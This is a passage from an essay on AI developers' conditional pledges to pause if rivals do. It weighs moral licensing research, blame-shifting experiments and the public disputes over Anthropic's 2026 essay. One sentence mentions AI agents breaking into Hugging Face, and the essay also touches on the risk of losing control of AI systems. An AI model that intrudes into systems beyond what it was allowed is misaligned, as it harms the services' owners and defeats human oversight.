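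Governments had done less than the companies, though neither Washington nor Beijing had pledged to stop if others did, so neither had broken such a pledge. The new channel for reporting AI incidents is a modest first step. A government that wanted a reciprocal stop could make the other side a specific offer, pay for research on verification and let inspectors into its own data centres. It would also have less excuse than a company to cite antitrust law as an obstacle, because it can change the law.

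## Whether making the pledge makes it easier to carry on

Even a developer that sincerely pledges to stop if its rivals do might become less careful afterward. It may feel that it has done its part, and then approve a risky training run that it would otherwise have put off. Psychologists call this moral licensing, the proposed tendency to allow oneself worse conduct after doing or planning something good.

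### Credits and credentials

*Moral-psychological mechanisms of rebound effects from a consumer-centered perspective* describes two ways psychologists have proposed that licensing could work. On the credits account, a good deed is like a deposit in a bank. People who later do something bad still see it as bad, but feel that the good deed makes up for it. On the credentials account, the good deed changes how people see the later act. Someone with a record of fairness may not see their own dubious decision as unfair.

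A developer with moral credits would think, "This run is reckless, but we did offer to stop." One with moral credentials would think, "We're the sort of company that would stop, so this run can't be reckless." The second thought is probably more dangerous, because a developer that no longer sees the risk has no reason to reduce it.

The research began with *Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice* (Monin and Miller, 2001). In the first experiment, some students judged five blatantly sexist statements about "most women", such as that most women are not really smart. Others judged the same statements about "some women", which are harder to reject, and a third group judged no statements. All of them then imagined choosing someone to negotiate with builders for a cement company, and said whether the job suited one sex better. On a seven-point scale, where 4 meant that sex made no difference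 and higher numbers favoured a man, men averaged 5.1 after judging the "most women" statements, 4.4 after judging the "some women" statements, and 4.6 after judging none. Women's answers hardly differed between the groups.

In the second experiment, 132 students first picked one of five applicants for a job at a consulting firm. The best applicant was a white woman or a Black man for some students and a white man for the rest. The students then considered either the cement job or a post in a racist police force. Those given the chance to pick a woman or a Black man favoured a white man more for the second job, scoring 4.8 compared with 4.4 for the other students.

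Picking the best applicant took no particular virtue, since turning her down would have been foolish. Monin and Miller compare this to tokenism, in which an organisation points to its few minority employees as proof that it is egalitarian. If such weak evidence of virtue can license people, a pledge that requires no sacrifice might too.

### Planning to do good later

A developer that pledges to stop hasn't yet done the good deed. The psychologists Jessica Cascio and Ashby Plant tested whether expecting to do a good deed is enough to license worse behavior, in four studies published as *Prospective moral licensing* (2015). Participants anticipated helping with a fundraiser or giving blood, then either made a decision that could be racially biased or answered questions about their racial attitudes.

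Pacific Standard's *Planning to Do Good Tomorrow Gives Us Permission to Be Bad Today* describes one of the blood donation studies, which involved 94 students, none of them Black. The researchers asked some of them whether they would give blood if a blood drive were held on or near campus in the coming weeks. The 25 who said yes then expressed significantly more prejudice on a 20-item questionnaire than 29 students who had answered an unrelated question and 27 who had answered none. The other three studies had very similar results.

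When the students said they would give blood if someone else held a blood drive, they were making a small conditional pledge, and none of them had to give blood before filling in the questionnaire. But they could reasonably expect a blood drive to take place, whereas a developer that is confident its rivals will never stop doesn't expect to have to stop either. Nobody knows whether pledging a good deed that people never expect to perform would license them in the same way.

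The comparison also has the weakness that the first group contained only people willing to give blood, while the other two presumably contained both willing and unwilling people. Any difference in prejudice could partly reflect the kind of person who agrees to give blood, though it would be odd if such people were generally more prejudiced.

In a review published the same year, *When virtue leads to villainy*, Effron and Conway (2015) concluded that planning to do good is enough to license less virtuous behaviour. They also called licensing in general a reliable but modest effect, though later work has made its reliability hard to defend.

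### How well the evidence has held up

*A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* (2015) pooled the existing studies and estimated that licensed groups behaved worse than comparison groups by an average of 0.31 standard deviations (*d* = 0.31). If behaviour follows a bell curve, a random person from the licensed group would behave worse than a random person from the comparison group about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

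The review also found larger effects in published studies than in unpublished ones. This suggests that researchers or journals held back some disappointing results, which would make the average too high. Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, tried to correct for this in two ways. If small studies get published only when they find something striking, they will tend to report bigger effects than large studies, and the first method uses this pattern to estimate what a perfectly precise study would find. The second estimates how much less likely null results are to be published and adjusts for the missing ones. The first method reduced the effect to −0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero, and the second reduced it to 0.18. Kuper and Bott thought that the first figure might be too low and the second too high.

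They also found that a previous meta-analysis had recorded one effect, from a study of people who bought environmentally friendly products, as more than 3 when it should have been about 0.5. The original paper had labelled its standard errors as standard deviations.

Direct replications have mostly been disappointing. Kuper and Bott report that a multi-laboratory project repeated Monin and Miller's first experiment with 3,134 people and found an effect of only 0.15. *Licensing via Credentials* (2024) later repeated the second experiment as a registered report, meaning that reviewers approved the plan before data collection. Chambers (2024) titled his editorial recommendation of it *No reliable evidence of a 'moral credential' effect*.

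The broadest check comes from Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Licensing*. Instead of choosing famous experiments, they drew studies at random from those that they could run online, and repeated each with about two and a half times as many people. They counted 25 findings:

| Result | Original studies | Replications |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Licensing (good conduct led to worse conduct) | 73% | 8% |
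| Consistency (good conduct led to more good conduct) | 4% | 20% |
| No clear effect | 24% | 72% |

If licensing were as common and as strong as the original studies suggested, it should have appeared in far more than 8% of the replications. But Donnelly and colleagues tested people only online, and licensing may depend on having an audience.

That possibility comes from a more recent meta-analysis, *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* (2025). It sorted experiments by whether anyone could see what the participants chose, and corrected for publication bias by averaging over 36 statistical models. The effect sizes below are on nearly the same scale as *d*:

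| Whether others observed the choice | Participants | Effect before correction | Effect after correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No | 15,313 | 0.13 | about 0 |
| To some extent | 3,138 | 0.27 | about 0 |
| Explicitly | 546 | 0.65 | 0.51 |

So licensing may be mainly about reputation. People who have just shown an audience that they are good may worry less about what it will think of them next. Monin and Miller, however, concluded from their third experiment that credentials also partly reassure people about themselves, because students still favoured a white candidate when the answer was collected by a second experimenter who apparently knew nothing about their earlier choice. But that experiment had only 30 participants in three groups.

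AI developers make their pledges in public, where the evidence for licensing is best but still thin. The figure of 0.51 comes from 11 results, and its margin of error runs from 0 to 0.79. The same meta-analysis gives an effect of 0.53 for studies of *intended* good behaviour, the kind most like a pledge. That figure is based on only five results with 553 people and isn't corrected for publication bias. Elsewhere in the analysis, that correction removed most of the effect.

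It would be reasonable to think that a public pledge might license a developer, but not to count on it.

### Whether a pledge binds instead

Stating an intention can also make people more likely to act on it. In an experiment reported in *Compliance Without Pressure* (1966), Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser had a researcher ask Californian householders to display a small sign about safe driving. Two weeks later, someone else asked the same people to put a large, ugly billboard on their lawn. About 76% agreed, compared with 17% of householders who had not received the first request. Psychologists call this the foot-in-the-door effect, and usually explain it by saying that people who have done something small for a cause start to see themselves as its supporters.

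Ferguson (2024), a meta-analysis of studies that began with a good deed, reports when each pattern appears. Good deeds reliably led to licensing only when researchers measured bad behaviour afterwards, with an effect of 0.25. They reliably led to consistency only in foot-in-the-door studies where the later request was for help, with an effect of 0.44. If this carries over to developers, the effect of a pledge may depend on what happens next. A developer that goes back to its training runs might feel freer to take risks. But if campaigners or regulators follow the pledge with a request, such as to admit inspectors, the developer might be more likely to agree. Critics who dismiss every pledge as worthless could therefore be missing a chance to make such requests.

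Donnelly and colleagues list several other conditions that researchers have suggested favour licensing or consistency, but warn that nobody understands them well. Licensing may be more likely when a good deed required no sacrifice, or when people think of it as progress towards a goal. Consistency may be more likely when the deed did require sacrifice, or when people think of it as commitment to the goal. A conditional pledge requires little sacrifice, which favours licensing, but it also expresses commitment, which favours consistency.

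The effect of a token act may also depend on people's motives. In *Does a Low-Cost Act of Support Produce Slacktivism or Commitment?*, Moussaoui, Blondé and colleagues (2022) had people wear a badge or write a slogan in support of blood donation. Across three studies, this generally led to more support for the cause when the researchers had prompted people to think about helping others.

But consistency restrains a developer less than it might seem, because the pledge is conditional. Someone who has promised to stop smoking on Monday is inconsistent if they smoke on Tuesday. But if developer A has promised to stop only if developer B does, A can consistently carry on until B stops.

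In *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (2006), Peter Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran reviewed 94 tests of "if-then" plans, such as "if it is Monday morning, then I will go for a run". People who made such plans were considerably more likely to achieve their goals than people who only had the goals, with an average effect size of 0.65. These were mostly personal goals with cues that were easy to recognise, whereas a rival's secret training runs would be hard to detect. Still, a specific pledge could make A both more likely to stop if B stops and more relaxed about carrying on until then.

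### "Someone else would do it"

A conditional pledge is also a continual reminder to the developer that its rivals are carrying on. People may behave worse when they can argue that their own restraint would make no difference, whether or not the argument is sound. Economists have tested this by giving participants a real choice between money and avoiding harm.

In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (2020), Armin Falk, Thomas Neuber and Nora Szech had people choose between taking money and saving laboratory mice. Some participants decided alone about one mouse, which was killed if they took the money. Others decided in groups of eight, each without knowing what the rest had chosen, and all eight mice died if even one member took the money. Significantly more people chose to kill in the groups than alone. In an earlier version of the study, Falk and Szech also reported that people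 were more likely to kill the less they thought their own choice mattered.

This arrangement can kill many more mice even if joining a group changes nobody's mind. In an invented example, suppose 40% of people would kill when deciding alone. Eight people deciding separately would kill about three mice on average. If the same eight people joined a group, the chance that all eight would refuse the money is 0.6⁸, or less than 2%, so all the mice would almost certainly die. Each member's choice would matter only if the other seven all refused, and the chance of that is about 3%. Members who notice this have an even better excuse for taking the money, and those who might have refused have less reason to refuse.

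An AI race has a similar structure if one uncontrollable system is enough to cause the catastrophe. Each new frontier developer makes it less likely that everyone will hold back and easier for each one to believe that its own restraint is pointless. But developers can make agreements and could arrange to see one another's choices, which gives them ways out of this problem that the participants in the mouse experiment didn't have.

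In *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2023), Björn Bartling and Yagiz Özdemir tested whether people are more willing to take a selfish action when someone else could take it if they didn't. Participants were more willing when no social norm condemned the action, but not when a norm classed it as immoral. People apparently don't use the excuse "if I don't, someone else will" when everyone agrees that the act is wrong.

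It isn't obvious which situation AI developers are in. Many members of the public think nobody should build superintelligence until it is safe, but inside a frontier company, training the next model is routine. Altman has said that no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness. A norm like that could block the replacement excuse if people in the industry took it seriously and agreed on what counts as reckless.

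A conditional pledge could strengthen or weaken this norm. When a chief executive says that everyone ought to stop, employees hear that the work is dangerous, and some may become less comfortable with it. But they also hear that the company needn't stop until its rivals do. If the whole industry adopts that idea, its norm will permit each company to race as long as any other does. A developer could avoid sending this message by saying which risks it won't take, whatever its rivals do.

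### From students to developers

Nobody appears to have tested whether a conditional pledge changes what AI developers do. Researchers could test this directly by randomly choosing some of a company's managers to sign such a pledge, then asking all the managers to decide whether a borderline model was safe enough to train further. If those who signed approved it more often than the others, that would be evidence of licensing.

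Most of the existing studies looked at individuals, often students, making one decision with little at stake. A company's decisions take months and involve executives, engineers, lawyers and a board, only a few of whom may have had anything to do with the pledge. Billions of dollars in revenue might also outweigh any small effect of the pledge on how virtuous they feel. *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* found a slightly smaller effect in studies that used real money than in hypothetical ones, although the difference could easily be due to chance.

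There is a little evidence about companies. In *License to Ill* (2013), Margaret Ormiston and Elaine Wong studied 49 large American firms and found that firms with better records of social responsibility later behaved more irresponsibly. This fits licensing, but they couldn't assign firms to behave well or badly, so something else about the firms might explain the pattern.

The same problem would arise if developers that made pledges turned out to race harder. They might have pledged *because* they already intended to race. *The strategic pursuit of moral credentials* (Merritt, Effron and colleagues, 2012) found that people who expected to do something that might look racist, such as turning down a Black job candidate, first tried to show that they weren't racist. A pledge made just before a controversial launch could have a similar motive. In that case the pledge wouldn't have caused the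 launch, though it might have made the developer more comfortable going ahead.

Anthropic's behaviour after its June 2026 statement doesn't look much like licensing. In the following months it let outside evaluators in, delayed its next training run and promised its 14-day wait. But it also faced security failures and public pressure, and nobody can say what it would have done without the statement. One company's record can't show whether pledges generally make developers more or less careful.

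### Whether licensing would add to the blame

Suppose A approves a risky run because its pledge has made it feel virtuous. Then the pledge has made racing easier for A, but whether A is more to blame is a separate question.

The pledge certainly doesn't make A any less to blame. The credits theory describes how people feel, but it would make a poor moral rule. A student who plans to give blood next week is no less to blame for discriminating against someone today, even if the blood saves a life. A's position is weaker than the student's, because the danger it creates is real, while its promised stop depends on somebody else and may never happen.

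A might say that it didn't know the pledge had affected its judgment, because licensing is largely unconscious. That could be a fair excuse for someone who had never heard of the effect. But people who know that drinking affects their judgment can arrange a lift home before the party, and we may blame them if they don't. Similarly, a developer that knows about licensing can write down its safety requirements before it makes a pledge and have outsiders check that it hasn't relaxed them afterwards. Because the evidence for licensing is so uncertain, failing to do this would be a fairly minor fault compared with approving a reckless run.

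Critics also can't use average effects to show that a particular company licensed itself. Even if the effect were as large as 0.51, a random person from the licensed group would behave better than a random person from the comparison group about 36% of the time. To blame A for licensing itself, they would need evidence from inside A, such as a meeting where someone answered a safety objection by pointing to the pledge.

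Licensing, if it happens, is mostly a danger for sincere developers. A developer that would race whatever its rivals did doesn't need to give itself permission. A sincere developer may have scruples that would have slowed it down, and the pledge might weaken them. So a developer could satisfy Goodin's condition by being truly willing to stop, and still behave worse than if it had never made the pledge.

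Willing developers may still have good reason to make the pledge. Suppose making it leads A to skip a one-month wait that would have reduced the risk of catastrophe by 0.3 percentage points. On the original figures, a joint stop would reduce the risk by eight points. The pledge would therefore lower the risk overall if it raised the chance of a joint stop by more than about four percentage points. A could also commit to the one-month wait in the same statement, making it harder to treat the pledge as a substitute for waiting.

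## Whether the pledge shifts blame to the rival

A conditional pledge may also change how other people judge the developer. Suppose a journalist asks developer A why it is building something it thinks could kill everyone, and A answers that it would stop if developer B did. The interview then turns to whether B will stop, even though A hasn't explained why it is building the system.

Critics think such pledges are meant to shift blame to rivals. They say the pledge requires no sacrifice and depends on a condition the speaker doesn't expect anyone to meet, but gives the speaker someone else to blame. For example, a man might say he would sell his house and give the money to the poor if every other homeowner did the same. He may even mean it, but he will keep his house, look generous, and be able to blame his neighbours for the state of the poor.

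The pledge shifts the discussion to B whether or not A is sincere. Listeners learn little about A's sincerity from it, because A could easily make the pledge without meaning it.

There is some evidence that developers don't expect the condition to be met. Anthropic wrote in its June 2026 essay that earlier verification regimes took decades to build, and added, "We don't have that long." Jungpil Hahn, a professor at the National University of Singapore, thought the essay should be taken seriously but considered a pause structurally unlikely. The AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the companies' warnings are not a publicity stunt, since these fears are decades older than the companies. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, he thinks the chief executives are desperate for something to defuse the race but generally don't believe that anything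 can.

People can sincerely work for things they think are unlikely, though, and a global pause may be less far-fetched than the executives believe. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, by members of a research group, proposes ending production of chips that can train frontier models but allowing chips that can only run approved ones. A single Dutch company makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, so there are few places to control. An evader would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years and would have to hide the work. Governments haven't agreed to the plan, which depends on them, but a developer that calls its own condition for stopping hopeless should be able to explain what is wrong with proposals like this one.

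In *Dear A.I. Companies, the Doom Trolling Needs to Stop*, the computer scientist Cal Newport sees only two explanations for the companies' warnings. Either they believe their systems could do enormous harm, and must stop immediately and lobby to make everyone else stop, or they don't believe it and are frightening millions of people for money. He asks readers to imagine Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might burst into flames but that it could do nothing about it.

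Newport doesn't consider a developer that believes in the danger but thinks stopping alone would increase it. Ford could protect its own customers by recalling its trucks, whatever other carmakers did, but if A stopped, its customers would still be exposed to B's system. Still, he is right that "our competitors are less careful" would be a strange reason for Ford to give for still selling the trucks. He also argues in a blog post, *Dear AI Companies*, that companies can build very useful products from generative AI without heading towards catastrophe. If so, A has options other than racing or closing down.

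### The dispute over Anthropic's June essay

Many news outlets reported that Anthropic had called for a global pause. ControlAI, a campaign group that wants an international ban on superintelligence, disputed this. Its *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI* points out that Anthropic's essay only says it would be good for the world to have the option to pause. It makes the same complaint about an OpenAI post from the following week, which called for an international organisation that could make a coordinated slowdown possible.

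ControlAI thinks the vagueness is deliberate. It says the companies express concern to worried employees, politicians and members of the public while promising investors rapid progress, so that each audience feels the company is on its side. It notes that both companies are vague about slowing down but clear that they intend to automate AI research.

ControlAI is right about the headlines. If people believe that Anthropic proposed a pause and the rest of the world ignored it, they will blame the rest of the world for refusing an offer that nobody made and credit Anthropic with a stronger pledge than it made.

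ControlAI's use of a CNN interview is less fair. When Anderson Cooper asked whether Anthropic wanted the industry to slow or pause, its co-founder Jack Clark began, "We're going to keep building it." ControlAI quotes only that opening. Clark went on to say that the car he was driving had a gas pedal but no brake pedal, and that people might one day want to spread the benefits of existing advances and "take our foot off the gas". He told the BBC much the same in The Interview's *Jack Clark, Anthropic co-founder* (2026). ControlAI also says that when Cooper asked about the downside, Clark sidestepped the danger of losing control. He talked mostly about trust and verification, but he ended by asking how people could keep control of huge numbers of very fast AI scientists.

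Clark's full answer is consistent with the essay. Wanting the option to pause is also different from wanting a pause. Someone who expects AI to go well if developers take precautions may think that pausing today would waste years of medical progress, and still want the option to pause as one of those precautions. Someone who thinks the current course will probably kill everyone will find this maddening, especially if they suspect that a pause will no longer work by the time anyone agrees to one. The two disagree about how dangerous AI is, and both may be honest.

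But the car metaphor hides that each company can stop on its own, even though the industry as a whole has no brake pedal. Anthropic concedes that a pause by one lab is "achievable immediately", but objects that it would accomplish much less because it would only change who was in front. That may be a good reason for a lab not to pause, but it doesn't make the lab unable to pause.

The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus makes a different complaint in *No need to panic about Anthropic's new blog*. He calls the essay "to some degree" a bait and switch because it raises the fear of humans losing control but demonstrates only faster coding under human control. He thinks building AI that can do anything a human can will take new ideas as well as better code. He doesn't accuse Anthropic of blaming its rivals, and he says its argument for slowing down "should be considered". A Futurism article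 that accused Anthropic of hypocrisy quoted the "bait and switch" line but left out that remark, which made Marcus seem more hostile to a slowdown than he was.

If Marcus is right, Anthropic exaggerated the danger, so it is less to blame for building its systems and more to blame for alarming people. His reassurance about human control became less convincing the following month, when AI agents broke into Hugging Face, although that incident didn't involve an AI designing its successor.

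Other critics pointed to financial motives. According to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), Anthropic had reportedly filed confidentially for a stock market listing days before the essay, at a valuation approaching $1 trillion. Futurism added that Anthropic's models were widely considered the best in the field, so a pause would cement its lead. In September, Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* noted that Anthropic and OpenAI were trying to establish dominance before going public.

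The timing alone is fairly weak evidence, because a company attracts investors when its models are improving quickly, which is also when it has most reason to worry about their progress. The point about Anthropic's lead is stronger. The leader would lose least from a joint stop that kept every company in its current position, so it deserves less credit for being willing to accept one. A rival that refuses might care about safety but object to being stuck in second place, and it would be a little unfair for the leader to call that refusal reckless.

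Anthropic has since made some sacrifices. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that when the company delayed training its next model, it moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security work, with more than 100 other employees to follow. Smaller-scale research continued. These are the company's own figures, and they count against the idea that its concern is only talk. But Anthropic did this without waiting for its rivals, so it doesn't show that the conditional pledge required any sacrifice.

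### Why campaigners ask for the pledge anyway

Stop The AI Race protesters have marched through San Francisco more than once to demand a conditional pledge, which seems odd if such a pledge mainly helps developers avoid blame. *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (Sloan, 2026) describes a crowd in the low hundreds that walked from OpenAI's office to Anthropic's in July. The writer Robin Sloan says he wouldn't have joined a march against AI in general, but he liked this one because its demand was simple and the companies could conceivably meet it.

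Anthropic "expects" that it would pause, and the organisers want it to commit to pausing. In exchange4media's *‘Stop the AI Race’*, the organiser Michaël Trazzi says, "Once we have everyone agreeing on this conditional pause… we can enforce this." Employees could cite a chief executive's public statement when they object to a training run, and a senator could read it aloud at a hearing. Trazzi can't mean that a court would enforce it, because such a statement isn't a contract with the public.

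The campaigners want *every* developer to make the pledge, which is the best answer to the charge that it shifts blame. While only A has pledged, A can point to B's refusal, but once B pledges too, A loses that excuse and finds it harder to divert attention from its own conduct.

One developer can still defeat this plan by refusing, and the others may privately welcome the refusal. The developers also have to pledge to stop under the same condition. If developer A will stop when "all major labs" do, and developer B will stop when China does, both can truthfully say they have pledged while each waits for something the other hasn't promised.

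PauseAI, another campaign group, puts less weight on the companies' promises. Its *Theory of Change* says the group doesn't expect any single company or country to pause, so it works for an international treaty. This counts against the view that developers invented the need for coordination to excuse themselves, since some of their fiercest opponents agree that a lone pause is unlikely. But PauseAI is predicting what companies will do under pressure, and a company can't use that prediction to justify doing it.

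### When everyone blames someone else

Suppose developers A and B have each pledged to stop if the other does. A tells critics to talk to B, and B tells them to talk to A. Each is right that the other has not stopped, but this excuses neither of them. Someone who hears only one side may not notice that.

On the original figures, stopping together would remove eight percentage points of risk. Suppose A and B are in different countries, and the people who can put pressure on A, such as its customers, staff and voters, blame B for six of those points and A for two. The people who can put pressure on B do the reverse. Each developer then answers at home for only two points, and nobody with any influence holds anyone to account for the other four. These numbers are invented, but they show why it is convenient to blame a foreign rival. Americans can boycott an American company or vote out an American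 government, but they can do very little to a Chinese laboratory.

In the actual arguments of 2026, American developers cited one another, as Anthropic did when it weakened its promise to pause, and also appealed to the US government. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that AI executives and researchers increasingly thought they couldn't safely slow down on their own, and were urging governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint on everyone.

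The White House's science adviser put the responsibility back on the labs, replying that nothing prevents a lab from stopping if it considers its own products dangerous, according to *Everyone in AI wants to be stopped, so why is nobody stopping* (2026), a Times of India article. President Trump rejected a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China. China's state newspaper Global Times blamed the American companies. Its *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) said they wanted to preserve their market dominance and were still accelerating on computing power, new models and preparations to go public.

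Several of these statements are partly true. The labs are free to stop, China is competing, and American companies do have commercial motives. Yet the developers point to Washington, Washington points to Beijing, and Beijing points back to the developers, with none of them accepting responsibility for the race.

The companies' appeal to Washington is the most defensible step in the circle, because a government can do things they can't, such as bind all of them at once. Critics of the July open letter still found the appeal galling. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive: "It is their company. They could just stop." Sinofsky's criticism is unfair to most signatories, since an ordinary engineer can't stop a company, but it is reasonable when directed at Amodei, who can at least stop Anthropic.

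Blaming China predates the current argument about pausing. In 2018, a photographer captured Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a Senate hearing. If asked about breaking up Facebook, he planned to reply that this would strengthen Chinese companies. The reply had nothing to do with superintelligence, but it likewise turned a question about an American company's conduct into one about a foreign competitor.

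Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that describing AI as a race is risky even if nobody is racing yet, because it encourages people to cut corners and makes cooperation harder. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that the evidence didn't support the common American belief that China was racing to superintelligence, and that this belief could help start such a race. China's intentions may have changed since then. But if he is right, American officials who justify their own country's race by pointing to China's are helping to bring about the Chinese race they describe.

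### How observers assign blame

In *Shifting the Blame* (2012), the economists Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher tested whether people can shift blame. They put volunteers into groups of four. One volunteer could choose between a fair split, which gave everyone five points, and an unfair one, which gave the chooser and a second volunteer nine points each and the other two one point each. The chooser could also let the second volunteer decide. Afterwards, one of the two potential losers could pay to take points away from the others.

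The losers mostly punished the person who chose the unfair split, whether that was the first decision-maker or a second one who had been handed the choice. The first decision-makers seem to have expected this, since they handed over the choice far more often when the losers could punish them.

A conditional pledge is a little like handing over the choice, because "We will stop if B does" leaves it to B whether they stop together. So the experiment suggests that if B says no, people will blame B for the lack of a joint stop. But the first volunteer had nothing more to decide after delegating, whereas A still decides every day whether to train its own model. Bartling and Fischbacher found that the losers' punishments tracked how much each person's choice had raised the chance of the unfair split. If observers treat developers the same way, A should escape much less of the blame for what it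 builds itself.

A follow-up experiment is less encouraging. In *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary* (2013), Regine Oexl and Zachary Grossman let the first volunteer hand the decision to someone who could choose only between two unfair splits, so delegating ruled out a fair result. Delegators still received less punishment than people who chose an unfair split directly, and the intermediaries received more than they did when the first volunteer made the choice. This is close to what the critics fear. A developer may be able to shift blame by naming a condition that it knows nobody will meet.

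The losers' behaviour also shows that people can escape blame without deserving less of it. The delegator escaped some blame despite having arranged matters so that nobody, including the intermediary, could be fair. So even if polls showed that a conditional pledge made the public more forgiving, we would still have to ask whether the public was right.

Other research suggests that a pledge could backfire. In *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?*, Jillian Jordan, Roseanna Sommers and colleagues (2017) propose that people dislike someone who condemns a wrong and secretly commits it more than someone who simply commits it because the condemnation is a false signal. If I tell you that wasting energy is wrong, you will assume I don't waste it. Participants judged hypocrites even more harshly than people who directly lied about behaving well. But when someone condemned a wrong and admitted to doing it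 too, participants did not hold the contradiction against them. Admitting to an unrelated fault didn't help.

A developer that warns of a danger while building it looks like one of these honest hypocrites. Everyone knows that Anthropic builds frontier models, so its warnings don't deceive anyone about that. On this theory, people shouldn't judge it more harshly than a company that builds the same systems and says nothing. Tobacco companies hid what they knew about their products, so they are a much clearer case of false signalling than the AI developers that ControlAI compares to them.

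By making the pledge, however, a developer also signals that it would stop if its rivals did. If employees later leaked messages in which executives laughed at the idea of stopping, the theory predicts that the public would be angrier with that company than with one that had always said it would race. The extra anger would be deserved even if both companies had created the same danger, because deceiving the public is itself wrong. ControlAI's claim that developers say different things to different audiences is serious for the same reason, but ControlAI would have to show that what they say to one audience is false.

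A developer's conduct may also weaken its warnings. Shahzeen Attari and her colleagues found in 2016 that people considered climate researchers less credible, and were less inclined to take their advice about saving energy, if the researchers had large carbon footprints. If this carries over to AI, each new model A trains makes the public less likely to believe A's warnings, and so less likely to demand the joint stop A says it wants.

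The closest evidence on governments comes from research on "whataboutism", in which a country answers criticism by pointing to the critic's own misdeeds. Wilfred Chow and Dov Levin found in *The Diplomacy of Whataboutism and US Foreign Policy Attitudes* (2024) that such replies made Americans less supportive of their government's criticism, especially when the misdeeds were recent and similar. An American complaint about China's AI programme invites this reply, because the American programme is both recent and similar to China's.

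No published poll or experiment appears to measure how the public judges a conditional pledge by an AI company. A simple experiment could give everyone the same account of A training a dangerous model, then tell some participants that A has pledged to stop if B does, and tell some of that group that B has refused. Participants should rate A's blame and B's blame separately. If they had to divide 100 points between the two, any blame they added to B would come off A, even if they thought A was no less to blame.

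Finding more fault with one person doesn't have to reduce another's blame. If two people plan a murder together, a jury can hold both fully responsible, and learning that the second was crueller than it had thought doesn't reduce the first one's sentence. Measures that divide a fixed total, like the one that gave A and B four points each, are useful for comparing shares, but they can mislead readers into thinking that A becomes less to blame whenever someone finds a new fault in B.

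### When pointing at a rival is accurate

When developers and governments blame a rival, the rival is sometimes the real obstacle. The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* reports that, at a forum in Hong Kong, senior Chinese AI figures rejected American calls to slow down. "Development is paramount," said Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI. An American executive who says that influential people in China oppose a general slowdown is therefore telling the truth.

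Gao also said that restrictions should target systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals, which overlaps with American worries about self-improving AI. Another speaker, Gong Ke, called for mandatory incident reporting. It would therefore go too far to say that China will never agree to anything, although these were experts at a conference, and nobody had put a detailed offer to their government.

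Chinese developers would also slow down if American companies did. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that they are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow the Americans closely. It compares them to a cyclist who saves energy by riding behind the leader, because they learn from American models, copy methods that have already worked and avoid expensive mistakes. If following closely saves Chinese labs six months, and American labs hold back each new model for an extra six months, the Chinese labs lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the gap may hardly change.

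Limits on computing power or automated research would shrink the United States' lead, but ChinaTalk estimates that they probably wouldn't eliminate it. The estimates are rough, and Chinese developers might find other ways to advance. Even so, the estimates undermine the claim that American restraint would give China the lead, and an official who makes that claim ought to explain why they are wrong.

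If B has turned down a specific and fair offer, A can accurately say that B's refusal is why there is no joint stop, but the refusal doesn't explain why A is training a more dangerous model this month.
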